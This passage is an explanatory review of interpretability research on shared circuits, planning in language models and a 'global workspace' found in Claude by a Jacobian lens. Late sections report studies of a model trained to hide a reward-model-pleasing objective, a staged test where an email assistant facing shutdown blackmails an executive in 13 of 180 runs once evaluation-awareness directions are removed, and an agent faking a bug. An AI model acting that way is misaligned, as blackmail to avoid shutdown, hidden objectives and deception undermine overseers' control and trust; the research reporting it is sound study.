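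Addition and science questions appear to share most of their attention heads and MLP blocks, and ablating one task's circuit harms another task almost as much as its own. The tasks appear to use separate neurons, but two examples of the same task also share few neurons. Someone who compared only neurons might therefore conclude that a model adds 12 and 30 with different machinery than it uses to add 14 and 31.

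The measured overlap between circuits depends on other choices of method too. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two scoring methods produced circuits whose heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under a single method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that tasks share far more components than connections between components, so the same pair of tasks can look similar or different depending on which of the two is counted.

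These results also affect how to interpret earlier findings. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, identifying the recipient in a sentence about giving something and naming the colour of an object, shared 78 per cent of their attention heads. Li and Subramani point out that such overlap could mean that the tasks share an algorithm, or only that every task needs those heads.

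Researchers can also test whether the circuit for one task works on another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a test in which the model performs task A while activations from an altered prompt replace everything outside the circuit for task B. The score measures how much of the model's normal behaviour survives. This test can reveal that one circuit supports both tasks even when the circuits found for each have few parts in common. However, researchers divide the score by how well task A's own circuit does, so a small divisor can make the transfer look much better than it is.

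### One antonym in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues' study of antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much the test can affect whether a computation appears to be shared. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for "small" and for opposites activate features for large size, and features that track the prompt's language determine which word the model writes. The features for "small", opposites and large size seem to be the same in all three languages.

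Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 (74 per cent) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37 per cent) appeared in all three attribution graphs after pruning. The second figure is lower because a feature can be active on a prompt and still contribute too little to the answer to survive pruning. A feature near the threshold could survive in French but not in Chinese. Both figures also depend on the choice of these 27 features, which leaves out those the researchers had already classified as specific to one language.

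Transfer gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced the antonym features in all three prompts with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language. They had to use six times the natural activation, which raises doubts about whether the model works this way without intervention. But the replacement began to take effect at about four times the natural activation in all three languages, as expected if they share a mechanism. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.

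The researchers also measured how many active features a paragraph of ordinary text shared with its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the middle layers were the most likely to be shared between translations, while those near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages used different alphabets.

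English acts as a default even in this shared mechanism, because the features for large size affect English words more directly than French or Chinese ones. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, a central step that the attribution graphs miss because they hold attention patterns fixed.

### Why overlap can be too low or too high

Transcoders tend to split a concept into several features, so the overlap researchers measure with those features is a lower bound on the true overlap. Suppose a model represents "opposite of" in a single direction that it uses in every language. If a transcoder learned one feature for English and another for French, the measured overlap for that concept would be zero.

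Li and Subramani's results are consistent with this, since finer units gave less overlap even within one task. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse features gave circuits about as specific to a task as neuron circuits, and only slightly more consistent across examples. But this does not prove that splitting is the cause, because a model may really use somewhat different parts for different examples of a task.

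Generic components make overlap look too high when the question is whether tasks share a particular computation. A feature that detects numbers might be active in a sum, a train timetable and a sentence about one remaining dog, so these tasks would share it even if they shared nothing else. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) common to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads attends mainly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which has little to do with any particular task.

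Shared answer formats can have the same effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares reasoning tasks that all require a yes-or-no answer, and cautions that the comparison cannot separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. Two planning tasks that end in a choice between "is" and "are" would raise a similar problem.

The lower bound therefore applies to shared machinery of any kind, and the overlap may still overstate how much of a specific computation is shared. Transfer and selective ablation give better evidence about that computation, but their negative results are ambiguous. A transfer can fail because the second task stores the same information in a different form, and an ablation can leave a task unharmed because the model can reach the answer another way. For planning, the most informative ablation would harm two unrelated planning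 tasks without harming a third task that uses similar words and answers but requires no planning.

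## Whether different planning tasks use the same circuit

Besides couplets, researchers have looked for planning in grammar, question answering, program code and puzzles about stacking blocks. The grammar tasks are the shortest. To write "an" before "accountant", a model has to plan only one word past the next one, but such a small task makes it easier to identify which parts of the model are involved, and so to compare tasks.

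### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". Only 105 of the answers take "an", so a model that always writes "a" gets most of them right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose steadily through the 4- and 8-billion models and passed 80 per cent at 14 billion.

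The smaller models mostly knew the answers. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters named the intended noun more than 80 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones did so more often than not. What they lacked was the ability to use the noun one word early. In Qwen-3 14B, the attribution graphs show how this happens:

1. Features for accounting become active at "is".
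2. They activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its opening letters.
3. These activate features that promote "an" as the next word.

To test this route, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule that picks out the features for the planned noun. When a model had chosen the right article, setting those features to zero lowered that article's probability. When it had chosen the wrong one, raising the features to five times their normal activation sharply increased the right article's probability, while boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Both interventions had an effect almost only when the right article was "an". The model uses "a" by default, so it needs the planned noun mainly to override that choice.

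The researchers froze the model's other features and boosted the noun features. This lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it, which ruled out a purely direct effect.

The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have the same circuit in an unreliable form. They had many planning features active when they got an "an" case right but far fewer when they got one wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases.

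### Verbs, gender and measure words

The second task needs arithmetic. If the prompt says there were five dogs and four of them left, the model has to continue "Now there" with "is", because the next number is 1. Qwen-3 models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" correctly, the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the two smallest failed. The failing models had again computed the right number, since they went on to write things like "there are 1 dog". The graphs resemble those for articles, with features for the number 1 activating features that promote "is", and zeroing or boosting the number features had the expected effects.

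The models did worse in Spanish, where they have to write "el" or "la" before a noun to match its gender, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). The prompts have the same form as the English ones, but no model chose "la" correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. The graphs contained few planning features, and changing those features had little effect. Some of them responded to the English word, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish, so the failure may reflect its weak Spanish more than its ability to plan.

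They also tested Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese nouns take a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. Using only ten sentences, the researchers swapped planning features from one sentence into another. After the swap, the largest model produced the measure word that suits the new noun 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the smallest. However, features that promote one particular measure word were often missing from the graphs, and freezing the other features removed only about half of the effect. Some planned nouns may therefore promote their measure words directly, because the two are close in meaning.

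Base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an" and much worse at choosing "is". If the two tasks shared a single planner, training that improved it should have helped with both. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text while the verb task involves mathematics, a focus of instruction tuning. The base and tuned models also received different prompts for the verb task, though the researchers found that this mattered little.

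### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles in a different way, by changing which noun the model will answer with. They chose 20 nouns, pairing each one that takes "a" with one that takes "an", such as "whale" and "elephant", and had Claude write questions that suggest each noun without naming it. They built steering vectors from these questions as they had for rhymes, and added them at a single position at the end of the question.

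Steering made the target noun more common in the answers and changed the article to match. For instance, models steered from "elephant" towards "whale" wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This held in all 23 models from the rhyming experiments, including the smallest. The result is compatible with small Qwen-3 models failing on "an", because a model can shift its articles in the right direction and still get many of them wrong.

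Steering recovered only part of the target noun's usual frequency when the question strongly suggested the other noun. It worked better on neutral questions, such as one asking which large mammal is endangered. As with rhymes, the vector may work by changing how the model represents the question's topic. Even then, the model has to use information about the coming noun to pick the article.

A small experiment on Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changes the number the model plans to give or only the verb before it. In the prompt, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the model has to continue "Now there". Unsteered, it continues with "are 3". With steering towards an answer of 1, it produced "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never produced "1". The verb alone therefore doesn't explain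 the changed answer, and for this prompt the steering vector seems to encode the number itself.

The example is a best case. Across the test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9 per cent of the time and never from 1 to 3. Steering away from 1 often changed "is" to "are" without changing the number, which suggests that the vector also carries information about the verb.

### Planning in program code

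Code gives a model more opportunity to plan, because a choice early in a line can constrain what it writes many tokens later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues studied 60 simple Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They looked for features that promote a token the model will write later, and subtracted those features early on. They classified a case as planning if this changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later token altogether. If the features mattered only immediately before the later token, they classified it as improvisation.

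One of the problems asks for a function that sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model writes the comma that introduces the sorting rule, features that promote the "1" it will write eight tokens later are already active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its function sorted by the wrong element.

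The method labelled 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. A problem gets no label when, for example, the later token already appears in the prompt or subtracting the features turns the output into nonsense. Nainani and colleagues found no rule that predicts when the model plans. The model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

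Some of their positive cases look doubtful. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the model writes the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers trace its plan for the "2" back to a feature on the word "find" near the start of the instructions. The prompt has apparently not yet named the problem at that word. A transformer's features at a given word depend only on the text up to that point, so this one can hardly have been part of a plan for that formula. The researchers also report features that met both of their criteria although only one of the ten tokens each feature most promotes was related to the task. Their test can therefore count a feature as a plan when suppressing it merely disturbs the model and happens to remove the later token.

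The same 2-billion-parameter model showed no planning on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. Maar and colleagues found that every model they tested plans its rhymes, but the two results may be compatible. The code study looked for a feature that promotes the specific word, so a model that prepares for a sound before picking a word would show planning in the steering test but not in this one. The circuit did contain features for sounds such as "et". The code study also tried only one couplet.

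The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. The researchers chose problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only do as well or worse. The planning problems may also have been harder. The base model's individual failures are more informative. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that leads to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right formula. On a problem about forming the largest number from a list of digits, it aimed for Python's "max" function instead of sorting the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

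### Planning to stack blocks

Block-stacking is closer to what people ordinarily call planning. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on Blocksworld, a puzzle that involves moving one block at a time to turn one arrangement into another. They trained the models on the puzzle and asked them to fill in the colours in a written plan. With six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61 and 63 per cent of the plans correctly, and the researchers analysed 400 of these correct plans.

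Probes predicted the colour in the sixth step from activations at the first step with an accuracy of 0.51, which is better than guessing among six colours, and accuracy improved closer to the sixth step. But the prompt contains the goal arrangement, so a probe might predict much of the last step from the goal alone. The models attended mainly to the goal and the most recent steps.

To see whether earlier steps help with later ones, Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all the previous steps and then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the right colour in the sixth by 0.24. This shows that the models use the record of past steps. Men and colleagues also take it as proof that the models aren't greedy, meaning that they don't consider only their next move, but a greedy model would also need information about which blocks it had already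 moved. The evidence that the models look ahead therefore comes from the probes. Men and colleagues did not compare the components involved with those for rhymes or grammar.

### Different heads for rhymes and for answers

Maar and colleagues made the most direct comparison between two planning tasks, writing rhyming couplets and answering questions, using the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, carry the rhyme into the second line of a couplet. These heads contribute little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 seems particularly important and most of the computation happens in the last layers. Maar and colleagues conclude that the two tasks involve distinct circuits.

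The table sets out what researchers have found in each task where they traced at least part of the route.

| Task and model | What the model represents early | What that changes | Parts that do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, Qwen-3 14B | The noun | "a" or "an" | Noun features, then features for the article |
| Verbs, Qwen-3 14B | The number, mainly 1 | "is" or "are" | Number features, then features for the verb |
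| Measure words, Qwen-3 14B | The noun | The measure word | Noun features, with specific measure-word features often missing |
| Couplets, Gemma2 9B | The rhyme sound | Words towards the end of the line | Heads in layers 30 and 31, then MLPs in layers 30 to 39 |
| Questions, Gemma2 9B | The answer | "a" or "an" | A head in layer 39, then the final MLPs |

Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion from their own tasks. Successful planning circuits often share a pattern in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the words before it. But the model does not use the same circuit for every task, and they describe its planning abilities as "piecemeal", with no unified mechanism.

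Maar and colleagues call planning a general mechanism and also say that its circuits are specific to each task. Both claims can be true because different components can produce the same pattern of behaviour. In every model and both tasks, activations at an early position influence a later word and the words leading up to it. The components that do this in Gemma2 9B differ between the tasks. The argument about motivations needs shared components, so a shared pattern of behaviour isn't enough to support it.

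Some stages of a plan may also be shared across tasks more than others. The model seems to use the same "accountant" features whenever accountants come up, whether or not it is planning, so any task could in principle use them to represent a goal. The step from that goal to the earlier words looks much more specific. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while the models continued children's stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Planning a noun therefore isn't enough to produce its article, and the surrounding text has to call for one.

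### How strong the case against a shared planner is

The evidence that language models use separate mechanisms for different planning tasks comes from small models. Qwen-3 14B had only just become reliable at choosing "an" and rarely planned a whole line of verse, so we can't tell from it whether a model that did both well would use the same circuit for both. Its failure on couplets is still some evidence against a general planner, which should also work on verse. But an article depends on the next word and a rhyme on a word perhaps eight tokens away, so a shared planner that worked only a few tokens ahead would also fail on couplets.

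The comparisons between tasks also rest mostly on inspection. For Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced the rhyme heads in four couplets and observed that those heads matter little for questions. But the model has to carry a sound in a couplet and a noun in a question, so different heads might deliver different contents to later components that both tasks use. None of these studies switched off the components behind one planning task to test whether this impaired performance on a second planning task but not on an unrelated one. Feature splitting in the transcoders may also exaggerate the differences between tasks.

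Outside planning, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a closer comparison, which found a 78 per cent overlap between the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks that look unrelated. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them.

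In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and others copy a candidate from earlier in the text to the output. The tasks differ in the step between these, where heads steer the copying away from the repeated name in the sentence about the ring but towards the right object in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues point out that circuits don't always overlap this much, since the circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another has almost nothing in common with the one for names, though that comparison used a smaller GPT-2.

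The heads that suppress wrong names were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. The researchers then adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do in the name task. Accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone.

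The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model, and copying a word from the prompt is not planning. But it shows that comparing circuits by inspection can miss shared heads, because three of the heads that matter for names would not appear in a list of the heads that help with colours. A similar test for planning would make the rhyme heads in Gemma2 9B carry a planned answer and check whether the article before it changes to match.

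### Why models might learn to plan one case at a time

Hanna and Ameisen explain the piecemeal pattern by arguing that a model learns to plan for a case when doing so lowers its prediction error enough to justify the parameters it takes up. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in English text, while couplets are rare, so a small model may learn to plan for the first and have no capacity left for the second. They argue that planning backward is also demanding because the model must both represent a later word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context. Preparing for a noun takes different steps from preparing for a rhyme.

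Ordinary training may also reduce the pressure to plan, as Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested in 2024. When a model learns from existing text, it always sees the correct previous words, even if it would have chosen others. Suppose it predicts "a" where the text has "an". It is penalized for that one error, then reads "an" and predicts "accountant" without difficulty. If it were writing its own text, it would have to continue from "a".

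Reinforcement learning could change this, because it often trains a model on text the model has produced, and the model loses reward when a poor early choice spoils the result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan, but they did not test the idea. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on the rhyme-planning measures of Maar and colleagues, while among the Qwen-3 models tuning helped with verbs and slightly hurt with articles. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, though, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

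More pressure to plan may not produce a shared planner, because a model could instead learn a separate habit for each kind of task that earns reward. But if preparing for a later word takes up capacity in every new context, a model that has to plan in thousands of contexts would save capacity by reusing some of the machinery. So the training-loss explanation accounts for piecemeal planning in small models, but it doesn't imply that larger models will plan this way too.

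## Evidence for a general-purpose workspace in Claude

The best evidence that a large model shares something across unrelated tasks comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of their experiments, repeated key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

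They borrow the idea of a workspace from a theory of the human brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run side by side without awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They ask whether some of its internal representations do the job of such a workspace, which they break down into five properties:

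- The model can report the contents in words.
- It can bring a concept in and hold it there when asked.
- It uses the contents as unspoken steps in its reasoning.
- Many different computations can use the same content.
- Routine processing does not depend on the contents.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers began with the first property and looked for directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

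1. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text and record the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. For a given layer, calculate how a small change to the activation at one position would change the final-layer vector there and at every later position. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages.
4. Multiply any new activation by the average matrix and apply the model's own output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

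If h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and z(u) is the final-layer vector at position u, then

J = average of ∂z(u) / ∂h(t), over passages and over all positions t and u ≥ t,

and the scores for an activation h are

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix that converts final-layer vectors into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own J.

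Averaging is important because the Jacobian on a single passage reflects both what an activation generally disposes the model to say and how that passage uses the activation. The average mostly keeps the general disposition, so the top-scoring words are those the activation would make the model more likely to say across many contexts, whether or not it is about to say them. The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues applied to Leela, is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. It gives mostly noise in the earlier layers where the Jacobian lens starts to give readable words.

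Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction, called a J-lens vector, and the researchers can use these vectors to edit an activation as well as to read it. To swap one concept for another, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and measure how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then compute

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. The rest of the activation stays as it was.

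### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They chose 25 because about that many vectors were active above chance at a typical position. The J-space component never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations beyond what random directions would.

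The lens gives useful readings only in a middle band of layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. In the last few layers, its scores mostly predict the next token. In the first third, they are mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether these layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

Within the band, Claude's MLP layers also amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies these vectors from one position to later ones. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of heads that did this most selectively, Claude's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off random heads. But Claude's success rate at reporting a concept the researchers had inserted into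 its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

### Reporting a concept and holding it

In a simple test of reporting, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" had a high lens score. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" vector for "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. Swaps in other categories also moved the new item towards the top of Claude's likely answers.

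To test whether Claude can hold a concept on request, researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens gave "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the copied sentence.

This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it first appears, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling Claude to focus on it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept barely helped keep it out, though describing it as irrelevant did help. A second experiment shows more clearly that the J-space can change separately from the model's record of its input. When the researchers asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose sharply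 in the lens, but the reading from a probe that detected the real programming language in the rest of the activation hardly changed.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires Claude to think of a spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step for a random alternative produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Those swaps took effect later in the model than swaps of the unstated step.

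The lens selects directions because they influence the model's output, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes that output. Gurnee and colleagues answered this objection by constructing representations of the same concepts without the lens, from average activations on related prompts. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

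| | Naming an item Claude has thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation's variance inside the J-space | 6 to 7 per cent | Roughly 10 to 15 per cent |
| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Success when swapping only the part inside the J-space | 59 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Success when swapping only the part outside | 5 per cent | 28 per cent |
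| The same, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal value | 0 per cent | 6 per cent |

The naming task counts as a success if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers, and the two-step task if the answer that follows from the new item is the most likely one. In both tasks, a small part of the representation accounted for most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder had an effect mainly because later layers used it to write the concept into the J-space.

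An arithmetic example shows how separate steps pass results to each other. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contains "21", then "42", then "49". When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the model answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, it answered 70, which is 63 + 7, so the effect of the same number depended on which step's result it replaced. The J-space can also contain operations, since replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so Claude seems to do the first addition elsewhere and put only its result in the J-space.

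### One country, several questions

If the J-space is a workspace, several different computations should be able to use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude for facts about a country, such as France's capital, main language and continent. When they made the same swap of "France" for "China" in the J-space on every prompt, Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the currency also changed to the yuan. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

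This transfer test is good evidence of sharing, but France is from the category that worked best. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The new answer came out on top in 76 of the 192 trials:

- Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials.
- Months succeeded some of the time and animals rarely.
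- Number words succeeded in none of 48 trials.

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. In most failures Claude still gave the original answer, and swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may work with small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them inside the workspace in a form that does not match the vectors for number words. Results from the lens cannot show which explanation is correct.

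The questions about countries are also quite similar, since each requires Claude to recall a fact about a place. The experiment shows that several kinds of recall can use the same representation, but not that they share the steps that follow, or that unrelated skills such as rhyming and coding use it too.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

A concept may be present in the J-space during a task that does not depend on it. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, though, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the lens readings in every case, but it affected only the answers that had to name the language or reason from it. Similarly, Claude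 can break lines at the right width without a character count in the J-space, but a count appears there when it has to state the width.

They then removed most of the J-space content at once. At every position in a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words Claude was likely to write next, since deleting those might have just blocked the next word. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

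On a set of fourteen tasks, the damage varied widely:

- Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, odd-one-out questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.
- Two-step questions, analogies, translation, summarisation, trivia, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets all fell well below the level of the unaltered Haiku 4.5.
- Mathematical word problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

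Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", but they cannot predict which tasks those will be. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, which would make it circular to explain the results by saying that automatic tasks don't use it. The division is not simply between fluent speech and reasoning, since trivia and translation are not obvious cases of multi-step reasoning.

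The ablation also doesn't show that the J-space contains a general reasoning procedure. In the researchers' examples from ordinary text, the ablated model wrote plausible continuations but lost a fact about the context, such as the subject of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist. Two-step questions could fail for the same reason. If the ablation removes "spider", Claude can't look up how many legs a spider has, even if the machinery for looking it up is intact.

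### Planned words, strategies and goals

Gurnee and colleagues tested planning directly with a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" was already in the J-space. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, as backward planning requires. But this is a single couplet, and the researchers made the swap at every position, including just before the rhyme, so "light" could have influenced "morning" from nearby, without Claude retrieving a plan from the start of the line.

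Other couplets support the view that Claude stores the rhyme early. On a set of poetry prompts, the researchers read Claude's activations at a newline, the position that held the planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Jacobian lens recovered the upcoming rhyme there much more reliably than the logit lens did. This shows that the rhyme is present in the activations, and the swap in the soldier couplet is the evidence that Claude uses it.

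The J-space can also hold a choice between strategies. In one game, Claude sees a series of past choices between A and B that ends in A, learns that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and has to choose again. Both strategies appear in the prompt, but the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the J-space contents between the two prompts reversed the choice in both directions, so the selected strategy determines the action. The experiment does not show how Claude selects the strategy, or whether it compares the likely results of repeating and switching.

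To study goals, the researchers used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to cater to the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. At the start of its replies, the words "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 in the lens, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. So something related to the goal stayed in the J-space even when the task was unrelated to it. The researchers did not delete the two words to test whether the model's behaviour depended on them.

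The researchers did run such a test on Sonnet 4.5, in a staged scenario where an AI email assistant could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers deleted the vectors for words that mark a situation as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, one representation seems to have kept the model from choosing an action it could otherwise choose.

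Training can also put new contents into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and Claude had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained version. On a second benchmark, deletion reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained version more deceptive. The contents of the J-space can therefore influence conduct across a whole task, and if a motive could change those contents, it might influence conduct in the same way.

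### Critics, replies and replication

Before publication, Anthropic invited comments on the work from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they accept that the J-space makes selected information available for flexible use, and also claim that the workspace emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model, before any training as an assistant, but they have not traced when or why it appears. The claim about planning is therefore plausible but untested.

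Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, and noted where new analyses followed. Two of these are relevant to how the workspace functions.

The theory predicts that contents enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. The first draft had not shown this, so Gurnee and colleagues tested it by blending the input representations of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [blend]". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it settled close to one country or the other. This pattern was visible without the Jacobian lens, so it is also evidence that the band of layers is a real feature of the model and not an artefact of the tool.

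Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot for a workspace, since human working memory holds about three or four items. In further tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six words were in the J-space at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. Claude could hold two concepts at once with little interference. But when it held a concept while doing arithmetic, the answer reached the top of the lens readings in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when it did the arithmetic alone.

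They consider the lack of loops a key remaining difference from the brain, which can keep a thought active and continue working on it. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a transformer's depth can substitute for a loop for a limited number of steps, after which the model can continue only by writing intermediate results and reading them back. A plan that needs many rounds of revision would therefore not be completed in a single pass, whatever the workspace holds.

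*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains the other two invited comments. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote one. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the other. It includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes those findings less likely to be peculiar to Claude. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of the lens on open models. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models have a workspace as rich as Claude's, a reduced one or none.

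### A shared format is not a shared planner

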